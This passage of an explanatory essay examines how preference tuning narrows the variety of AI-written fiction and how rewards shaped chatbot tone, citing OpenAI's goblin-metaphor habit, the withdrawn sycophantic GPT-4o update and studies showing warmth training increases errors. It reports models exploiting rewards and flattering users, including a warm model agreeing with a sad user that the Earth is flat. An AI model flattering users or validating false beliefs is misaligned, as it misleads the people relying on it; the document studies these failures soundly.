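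Each arrangement had only about 24 chains, so the differences in creativity are uncertain, and none of the differences between the four mixed arrangements was statistically significant. The differences in variety are larger and more reliable. The ratings came from general readers, who also preferred AI writing to human writing in most of the blind tests described earlier. Trained readers might have rated the human stories higher. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model, and a newer one might respond more to a reviewer.

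### When sameness is a fault

People often want less variety. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract twice wants the same summary both times, and a company wants its chatbot to describe a refund policy the same way to everybody. Some of the variety that post-training removes from fiction is no loss either. The base OLMo model's continuations of *New Yorker* stories varied about six times as much in style as the authors' endings, partly because they were short and unstable. If a model stops producing abrupt or incoherent stories, its output becomes less varied but also better.

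Sameness becomes a fault when someone has to choose among the outputs or read many of them. A parent who asks for a new bedtime story every night will soon notice that Elias keeps appearing, as will a magazine editor who receives fifty lighthouse stories in a month. A writer who asks for ten plots and gets one plot with ten sets of names loses the main benefit of asking for ten. Similarity to other people's stories doesn't matter to someone who wants a single story about her grandfather's funeral, unless the stories are similar because the model ignored what she told it about him.

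A developer therefore needs to know which kinds of variety post-training removed. She can't learn this from embedding distances, because a failed story and an original one may both be far from the average. She could have readers judge the unusual stories that the base model writes and the trained model no longer does, and count how many they would want to keep. Li, Zhu and colleagues call for reader studies of their measures, but no experiment has yet made this comparison for fiction.

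## Why preference tuning narrows writing, and what reduces the effect

In the experiment with OLMo, DPO more than halved the stylistic variety among five continuations of the same story. One explanation is that training turns a slight preference among readers into a near-certainty. This follows from the two formulas that preference tuning uses, even if the raters have no bias. Another explanation is that raters favor familiar text.

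### How a small majority takes over

Preference tuning raises the average reward of a model's outputs and subtracts a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the model can write two funeral stories, A and B, and training shifts a little probability from B to A. The average reward rises in proportion to the gap between the two scores, r(A) − r(B). The penalty rises in proportion to:

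β × [ln(probability of A now / at the start) − ln(probability of B now / at the start)]

The shift pays off as long as the gain in reward is larger than the added penalty. At the optimum the two are equal, which means that every output's probability is proportional to:

probability at the start × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the model starts out equally likely to write A and B, and 60% of readers prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the scores is ln 1.5, so the odds of A after training are 1.5 to the power 1/β. At β = 1 the odds are 1.5, and the model writes A 60% of the time, matching the share of readers who prefer it. At β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the model writes A about 98% of the time, even though 40% of readers prefer B.

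With more stories to choose from, the loss is larger. If the model starts with ten equally likely stories and readers prefer one to each of the others by 60 to 40, that story's share rises from 10% to 14% at β = 1, and to 86% at β = 0.1. Asking more readers would not change this, because a million people who split 60/40 produce the same gap as a hundred.

A developer could keep β at 1, but then the model would keep producing bad outputs too. If readers prefer a coherent story to a garbled one by 95 to 5 and the model starts out equally likely to write either, it will still write the garbled one 5% of the time. At β = 0.1, it will practically never write the garbled one. But a low β also removes good alternatives, because the formula applies the same arithmetic to a story that 40% of readers prefer as it does to a mistake.

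### One reward for readers who disagree

The calculation assumes a single reward describes all readers. When readers have different tastes, the averaged reward can favor a story that is nobody's first choice. Suppose a third of readers like a grim funeral story best, a third a comic one and a third a religious one. Everyone's second choice is a gentle story about a garden, and readers have no consistent preference between the remaining two. The gentle story then beats each of the others by two to one, because the only readers who prefer the other story are the third who like it best. The other three stories tie. If all four start out equally likely, the gentle story makes up 40% of the output at β = 1 and 99.7% at β = 0.1.

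This results from the averaging. In 2024, Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that training on the pooled choices of people with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites that result and a newer one by GX-Chen and colleagues, who found that under common combinations of reward and drift penalty, the optimal model concentrates on a narrow range of outputs. Developers therefore cannot rely on the penalty to preserve variety. If the developer knew which third a reader belonged to and trained on each group separately, every reader could get her favorite, although she might get the same story each time she asked.

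The calculation also assumes that training reaches the optimum. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, so a model may keep more variety than the formula predicts. A low β also magnifies the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model slightly overrates stories that end with a maxim, those stories can come to dominate the output, just as story A did.

### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the preferences themselves are partly to blame. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to think better of text that is easy to process. Raters may therefore prefer the more familiar of two equally good texts, a tendency called typicality bias. The paper models it as a bonus:

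reward = true quality + α × ln(probability at the start)

Here α is the strength of the bias, and the starting probability measures how typical a text is. (The paper's version also has a noise term, which cancels.) Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum makes each output's probability after training proportional to:

(probability at the start)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

Suppose the starting model writes two equally good stories 60% and 40% of the time. Without the bias, training would leave them at 60/40. With α = 0.57, the paper's main estimate, and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. The odds become 1.5 to the power 6.7, or about 15 to 1, so the split shifts to about 94/6 in favor of the story the model already wrote more often.

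The estimate comes from HelpSteer, a collection of chatbot answers that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs in which both answers to a prompt had the same correctness rating, and used a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, to measure how probable each answer was. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating, so it won about 59% of the time. A second base model gave an α of 0.65.

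The 94/6 result illustrates the formula but does not predict what would happen to real stories, because the paper estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. If two 500-token stories start at 60/40, their per-token averages differ by less than 0.001, and a bonus based on that difference would move the split only to about 60.1/39.9. The answers in HelpSteer differed by much more. A 1.42 to 1 preference for the more typical answer becomes 33 to 1 at β = 0.1, on top of any advantage the answer had at the start. The bias can therefore still matter, but mainly between texts that differ clearly in predictability.

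It is also uncertain how much of the 59% reflects a preference for familiar text. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, organization or length, and a clearer answer may be both more probable and more helpful. The regression has no term for length. In a broader check of four preference datasets, the preferred text was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, but the check did not match texts for correctness, and GPT-4 made the choices in one dataset.

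The raters mostly judged ordinary chatbot answers and summaries, and fiction may be different. Reddit users tended to vote for stories with a twist, and trained readers mostly rejected the prompted models' conventional prose. General readers, who liked stories that were easy to follow, fit the theory better. A group tired of familiar stories would have a negative α, and training on its choices would spread the probability more evenly. At α = −0.05 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 0.5 and the 60/40 split becomes 55/45.

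### Comparisons before and after tuning

Reinforcement learning from human preferences does not always make a model's writing less varied. In an early controlled comparison published by Robert Kirk and colleagues in 2024, as Skobelev and colleagues describe it, the method made summaries less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference when the task was to follow instructions.

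Zhang and colleagues measured the loss of variety in poetry across successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. Each version continued poems from their opening lines, and the researchers scored variety as one minus the average similarity of the continuations, expressed as a percentage. The base model scored 45.4%, the version after imitation training 20.8% and the version after DPO 10.8%. The Tulu 3 team had used GPT-4o's grades to make preference pairs, so the second drop shows that DPO can narrow writing when a machine does much of the choosing, but it is not good evidence about human taste.

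How much variety a model loses depends on the training data as well as the method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 models from the Olmo 3 family on 15 tasks. Two branches of the family went through imitation training, DPO and reinforcement learning in the same order but with different data, and they lost different amounts of variety. Skobelev and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that some models lose the most variety during imitation training and others during DPO.

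In their own experiments, published in September 2026, Skobelev and colleagues found that imitation training can also increase variety. They measured the collision rate, which is the probability that two independent answers to a question match, and divided the model's rate by that of the people it was meant to imitate. If people split 50/50 between two answers and the model splits 90/10, the ratio is 0.82/0.50, or 1.64, so the model is too uniform. If people split 80/20 and the model splits 50/50, the ratio is 0.50/0.68, or 0.74, so the model is too varied.

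The researchers tested four small Gemma and Qwen models on three large opinion surveys and a collection of human-written programs. On the surveys, three of the four models were too uniform before fine-tuning, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On the programs, where similar solutions counted as partial collisions, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were too varied and others too uniform. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought the ratios close to 1 on the surveys and moved them towards 1 from both sides on the programs.

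The researchers also proved that the gap between the two collision rates cannot exceed the square root of a standard measure of how badly the model predicts human answers. A model that imitates people accurately enough must therefore match their variety. This result is encouraging for a developer with a large and varied collection of stories, although the experiments included no fiction. It does not apply to preference tuning, because training a model to maximize reward does not train it to write each story as often as people do. Skobelev and colleagues say that the causes of narrowing built into preference tuning persist however much preference data a developer collects.

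### Asking for several answers at once

The easiest remedy to apply changes only the prompt. Verbalized Sampling asks the model for several responses, such as five jokes, and a probability for each. A model that has narrowed to one most likely response per prompt will tend to repeat the same joke when asked for one. When asked for five, its most likely response is a list, which has to contain different jokes. Zhang and colleagues argue that stating the probabilities increases variety further, because it lets the model describe the wider range of responses it learned before post-training. Their proof shows that this is possible if the stated probabilities are accurate, but it cannot establish their accuracy.

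One prompt asked for a story that begins "Without a goodbye". When asked three times for a single story, the model wrote each time about a woman called Elara who disappears from her partner's bed. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote about a friend's curt email, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

The researchers had online workers compare pairs of outputs from the same method and rate them from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

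| Task | One request per output | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. For poems and stories, the probabilities seem to have made more difference, but each figure is based on 30 pairs from one model, and most pairs had only one rater.

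In automatic scores for stories, the list accounts for more of the gain. Averaged over nine models, variety rose from 22% with single requests to 30% with a list and 35% with a list that included probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that on questions with many correct answers, Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all the answers. With GPT-4o and a limit of 100 answers, the plain request covered 93% of the correct answers, compared with 87% for Verbalized Sampling.

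The paper's headline 25.7% improvement in human evaluation scores refers to variety. Quality in these experiments was judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not by people, and its average score for stories fell from about 60 out of 100 with single requests to about 57 with either kind of list. The drop was larger for weak models (50 to 43 for GPT-4.1-mini) and absent for some strong ones. The same judge had performed at chance when ranking GPT-4o's stories in the Reddit experiment, so the actual effect on quality for readers is unknown. Someone who wants one story also has to wait for five and then choose.

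On the Tulu 3 poems, Verbalized Sampling scored about 30% for variety after DPO, compared with 10.8% for single requests. The higher score is two-thirds of the base model's, so the model could still produce much of its original variety after post-training, even though single requests didn't bring it out.

### Changing what training rewards

Other remedies change the training itself. Li and colleagues, in their work on OLMo's fiction, describe a method by Jack Lanchantin and colleagues that builds preference pairs in which the preferred output is both rare and good. In the formula, this adds a negative α, which cancels the raters' typicality bias if the two are equally large. Many rare outputs are failures, so the developer needs a judge that can tell an original story from a failed one, but most LLM judges did little better than chance at picking the more creative of two competent texts.

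Deviation-weighted DPO, by John Joon Young Chung and colleagues, keeps the usual preference pairs but gives a pair more weight when the preferred output differs more from other answers to the same prompt. A third method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), rewards a group of answers for quality and for being far apart in meaning, as measured by embeddings. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes training the model to write differently in response to explicit markers for different modes.

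Solati Dehkordi and Lampos compared the second and third of these methods with their own, DivLM, which they published in October 2026. The first of its two phases trains the base version of a model, here Llama-3.1-8B, to predict text from novels and stories, using about 18 million tokens. This loosens the model's habits, but the base version does not follow instructions, so the researchers subtract the original base model's weights from those of the ordinary chat version and add 60% of the difference to the trained model. Adding more made the model more reliable but less varied.

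The second phase is reinforcement learning on groups of ten stories for the same prompt. A story can earn a reward for variety only if it passes at least two of three checks: it follows the prompt, reaches an ending and contains no comments to the user. The reward averages four scores, for genre, style, tone and names. The genre score is highest when the ten stories are spread evenly over nine genres. If six of the ten are fantasy, each of those six gets 0.5, and if all ten are, each gets 0. The name score falls faster with repetition. A story whose only name is Elara gets 0.55 if one other story in the group uses that name, and 0.05 if four others do.

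Three people then read sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts and rated each set from 1 to 5:

| Method | Quality | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| DQO | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Deviation-weighted DPO | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| DivLM | 4.02 | 3.87 |

DivLM scored a full point higher than DQO on variety, with no loss in quality. The readers did not rate the original Llama model, so the table cannot show whether DivLM writes better or worse than the model it came from. DivLM did better than the original on the automatic checks, finishing 98.5% of its stories instead of 72.6%, but these checks do not measure literary quality.

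The result for deviation-weighted DPO probably understates how well the method can work. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos trained that model themselves, and it finished fewer than 2% of its stories, which suggests that something in this setup went badly wrong. The result also shows a weakness in automatic measures of variety. By embedding distance, its stories were slightly more varied than DivLM's, but readers placed them far behind, perhaps because they saw little value in differences among broken stories.

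Both phases of DivLM contributed. Without the first phase, reinforcement learning on the ordinary chat model raised the average variety reward only from 0.38 to 0.45, compared with 0.71 for the full method. Rewarding embedding distance instead of the four scores moved the stories further apart in meaning but made them less varied in tone and style than they had been after the first phase. Even with the full method, the stories were less varied than human ones. Its ten stories covered between three and four genres on average, up from about two, and the embedding distance among them was 76% of that among human stories for the same prompts.

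### Whether the preferences are at fault

The typicality formula can help separate the raters' contribution to the narrowing from the training method's. With α = 0.57, the probabilities of two equally good stories go from 60/40 to 65/35 when β = 1, and to 94/6 when β = 0.1. Unbiased readers who split 60/40 between two stories produce 98/2 when β = 0.1. A low β can therefore narrow the writing even if raters have no typicality bias, and the bias has little effect unless β is low. The bias is also less certain than this arithmetic, because the evidence for it comes mainly from chatbot answers that may have differed in quality.

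Preference tuning thus narrows writing mostly because of how developers average and optimize preferences. Some of the narrowing comes from imitation training, which removed much of the variety in both OLMo's stories and Tulu 3's poems before preference tuning began. A developer who replaced every human rater with an LLM judge would probably get equally uniform writing, because the averaged reward and the low β would remain.

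Preference pairs carry no information about repetition across many stories, and no choice of β can fix that. DivLM adds this information through a rule about genres and names, which its designers had to choose. People could provide it directly if developers asked them to compare sets of stories, much as the readers in that experiment rated five at a time.

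## Conversational tone: case reports from deployed assistants

Someone who talks to a chatbot every day reads far more of its writing than a rater who compares two stories, so she may notice habits that no single comparison would reveal. She often notices tone, which is the manner of an answer rather than its information, and includes warmth, humor, formality and flattery. Two answers can give the same advice about a funeral speech in the same order, yet one can sound formal and impersonal.

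A developer's instruction to "be playful" leaves most decisions about tone to the assistant. If a man asks for help with the speech for his father's funeral, the assistant must still decide whether to joke at all, whether the joke may be about his father, and whether to make another one in the next answer. The developer could add an exception for grief, but the man may want to laugh about his father's terrible ties. Sibley's objection to rules applies here too, since the same remark can be kind in one conversation and grating in another.

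### How a reward for playfulness produced goblins

ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, with instructions to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that when the company trained models to follow these instructions, its models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, beginning with GPT-5.1 in November 2025.

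Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across the word "goblin" a few times asked the team to include it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody found this alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became much more common. The Nerdy personality then accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

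OpenAI next compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were, but even a small bonus can be enough to make such outputs more common. Under the formula for the optimum of preference tuning, with β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.1 for mentioning a goblin multiplies the odds of an otherwise equal answer by about 2.7.

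The reward applied only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion when it wasn't. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly through reused outputs. Some playful answers that earned high rewards mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often. Some of its answers were then used as examples for imitation training, which strengthened the habit. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the imitation data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

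OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward was based on human labels or written criteria, so the case is not evidence that either human raters or LLM judges favor mentions of goblins. It resembles the reward exploitation in the fiction experiments, where a model also learned to produce whatever its judge overrated. A human rater might have made the same mistake, because one "little goblin" in an answer can be charming, and the repetition is visible only across many answers, as with the lighthouses in AI stories.

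No evaluation flagged the assistant's habit of using the word "goblin", and nobody had a reason to count the word until users and employees noticed it. Counting it is as easy to automate as checking a sum, but a program that does so will not find the next habit. Deciding which other creatures to list also took some judgment, because most mentions of frogs in the training data turned out to be legitimate.

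OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". This rule is much more specific than "be playful", but applying it still requires judging what is relevant.

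### Flattery that trial users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The reward used to train it was based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

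An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while a signal based on clicks scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.58. If it has half the weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. The order reverses when the main signal's weight falls below about 57%, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

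OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, the habit of pleasing users by flattering or agreeing with them. But none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. Its behavior tests generally looked good, as did the trial with users. The expert testers who felt that something was off did not call it flattery, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

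OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much reliance on short-term feedback. A woman who hears that her business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up, then regret trusting the answer three months later, when her money is gone. OpenAI said it would change how it collects feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The company's commitment to block launches on qualitative grounds covers personality as well as problems such as hallucination and deception. The company also promised to explicitly approve the model's behavior for each launch, added tests for sycophancy, and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. The new tests automate part of the work, but the other changes give people more influence over the release, particularly experienced testers who can't yet explain what is bothering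 them.

One episode is weak evidence that such testers deserve this influence. People remember the testers' doubts because they turned out to be right. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it does not report how often testers doubted updates that caused no trouble.

### GPT-5: first too formal, then too familiar

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users missed the old model. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) describes a large number of complaints on Reddit and elsewhere that GPT-5's answers were shorter and less engaging. In a note that Willison (2025) reproduced on August 8, OpenAI promised that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o.

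OpenAI soon made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because users had found it "too formal", according to the company's comments in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that GPT-5 began using phrases such as "good question" and "great start" more often. OpenAI said its internal tests showed no increase in flattery. That result depends on how the tests defined flattery, because whether "good question" counts depends on the question and on how many other questions get the same compliment. Tom's Guide reports that the warmer version also provoked a backlash.

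In November, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.1 Instant, the most used model in ChatGPT, was "warmer by default and more conversational". The complaints about overfamiliarity that led to the goblins came after this launch. Within about three months, OpenAI had heard that its model was too formal and that it was too friendly. The complaints may have come from different people, and satisfied users had little reason to write. Public complaints can therefore show that a tone annoys some users, but not whether most want it changed.

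One remedy is to let people choose the assistant's personality. After the flattery episode, OpenAI conceded that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 added "Friendly", "Efficient", "Professional", "Candid" and "Quirky" to the settings OpenAI already offered. This avoids averaging everyone's tastes into one personality, but the personalities share a model, so habits from one can appear in the others. Most mentions of goblins came from the Nerdy setting, but the rest reached people who had never chosen it.

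Users can dislike a model's tone even when its writing is no worse. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* judged GPT-5 clearly better at creative writing than OpenAI's earlier models, in the same week that users were complaining about it. But OpenAI later admitted to a real decline. At a meeting with developers in January 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to complaints that GPT-5.2's prose was unwieldy by saying, "I think we just screwed that up" (quoted in Futurism's *Regression to Mean*). He hoped that later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5.

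Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that Altman attributed the decline to the company's focus on coding and reasoning. Developers can check many answers in both areas automatically. Altman did not give this as the reason for the focus, though it would be natural for a company to improve what it can measure and to learn about its prose from users. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so his remark does not describe its newer models.

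### Character from written principles

Clicks and complaints are not the only way to shape tone. A developer can describe a character in writing and have a model produce the comparisons. Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (2024) explains how the company did this, beginning with Claude 3. Its researchers listed traits in the first person, such as wanting a warm relationship with people while making clear to them that an AI can't develop deep or lasting feelings for them. The training then had four steps:

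1. Claude writes messages that a person might send and that are relevant to a trait.
2. Claude reads the traits and writes several responses to each message.
3. Claude ranks its responses by how well they fit the traits.
4. The company trains a preference model, another name for a reward model, on the rankings and uses it to train Claude.

RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* quotes Amanda Askell, who worked on Claude's character, as saying that the method works "without any human data". This is true of the comparisons, but Anthropic says that choosing and adjusting the traits is relatively hands-on, with researchers closely checking how each one changes Claude's behavior. People judge the effect of each trait rather than thousands of separate answers. Anthropic reports no measurements, only that many people found Claude 3 more engaging and that character training may be part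 of the reason. It adds that an excessive desire to be engaging would be a flaw, which a reward based on clicks could easily encourage.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a version of the method that others can inspect. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including humorous, sarcastic, loving and deliberately harmful ones, and trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts in character, and the small model answered the same prompts without instructions. The researchers labeled the larger model's answer as preferred in every pair because only that model had seen the persona description. No person or model compared the two answers before the researchers trained the small model on the pairs with DPO.

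In a second stage, each model added details that the description left out. It wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was then trained on them. The relaxed version of Llama, for example, expanded its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The researchers wanted such details because ten statements can't specify a whole manner of speaking. But the details a model adds can also be unwelcome, as OpenAI's creature metaphors were.

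The trained personas were stable. In one test, the original model gave an ordinary first answer, the trained model continued the conversation, and a classifier tried to identify the persona from the continuation. On a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy, the classifier scored between 0.66 and 0.84 after the first stage of training and between 0.86 and 0.95 after both. The training also made the three models more alike. For each model, the researchers ranked about 150 traits by how strongly it tended to adopt them when given a choice of two. The average correlation between two models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after all three had learned the loving persona. If several companies adopted similar descriptions, their assistants might come to sound alike even if no rater preferred that tone.

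The conversations were judged by a language model, GLM 4.5 Air, rather than by human readers. It rated the trained models' answers as more coherent than those of the same models given only a written prompt in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. But GLM had also written the answers that the small models learned to imitate, so its ratings may have favored a style close to its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and recommend human raters. Their results show that training can instill a described character and make it last, but they did not test whether people would enjoy talking to it.

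They also conclude that only the harmful persona noticeably lowered scores on standard tests, but Qwen's results on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods, are an exception. Qwen scored 54.7% originally, 47.4% with the loving persona and 47.9% with a persona that is supposed to tell hard truths. The other two models' scores changed less, and Gemma's improved slightly. Warmth cannot be the whole explanation, since the blunt persona did about as badly as the loving one, but the drop is a reason to test whether changing a model's tone also changes its factual accuracy.

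### Warmer answers with more errors

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten responses: two Llama models, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o itself. Human raters confirmed that the trained models' answers seemed warmer.

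The researchers tested the models on questions with known answers. Although warmth is a matter of judgment, its effect on accuracy was therefore easy to measure. The original models gave wrong answers 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, or about 60% relative to the original error rates. (The paper's summary gives 10 to 30 points, which is above the average for any of the four tasks and presumably describes particular models and messages.)

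The gap also depended on what else the user said:

| Message | Additional errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Question with an expression of emotion | 8.9 |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

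In one example, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

Ibrahim and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so training on rewritten conversations was not enough to cause the warm models' extra errors. Merely instructing models to be warm also increased errors, but the effect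 was smaller and less consistent.

An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions for rewriting the training messages. They told GPT-4o to make the messages "extremely warm", as if they came from the user's closest friend, and to validate the user's feelings. Some rewrites may also have validated mistaken opinions, and the researchers checked only 50 of the warm rewrites by hand. A milder or more carefully written style might reduce accuracy less.

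Some evidence suggests that the choice of training examples matters. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that training for warmth also made models easier to trick into harmful answers, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had found no such change on their own safety test. Cheung and Yang then rewrote the training conversations so that disagreeable users received warm, calming answers, which reduced the problem in the four models they tested. An assistant may need examples of how to be kind to someone without agreeing with them.

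The warmth experiment did not measure which version people preferred, so it doesn't show that they would choose the less accurate one. It raises that possibility only when combined with OpenAI's experience, in which trial users liked a flattering model and many others complained when its successor seemed cold. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may reward warmth over correctness, but also that people's ordinary writing may already mix kindness with evasion. Their training used imitation, not preference pairs, so warmth can reduce accuracy even if no rater rewards it. A developer who collects preferences about tone therefore needs a separate test of the facts, which can be automated for many questions.

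### What a published failure can establish

A company can trace a model's strange habit in ways outsiders cannot because it has the rewards, the training data and the conversations. In its account of the goblins, OpenAI makes a good case that a reward for the Nerdy personality changed the model's tone in other personalities. Mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired Nerdy, but the case still lacks reported results for a model trained from the start without the reward and the creature-filled data.

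None of these accounts shows how common such failures are. Companies decide which failures to publish, and the goblin case is less embarrassing than most. Rewards that cause no odd habits go unreported, as do habits that nobody notices. All three episodes also come from one company, which may be more open about its mistakes than others or may change its assistant's personality more often. Estimating a rate would require a record of every update, including the uneventful ones, with testers' opinions written down before the model's public release.
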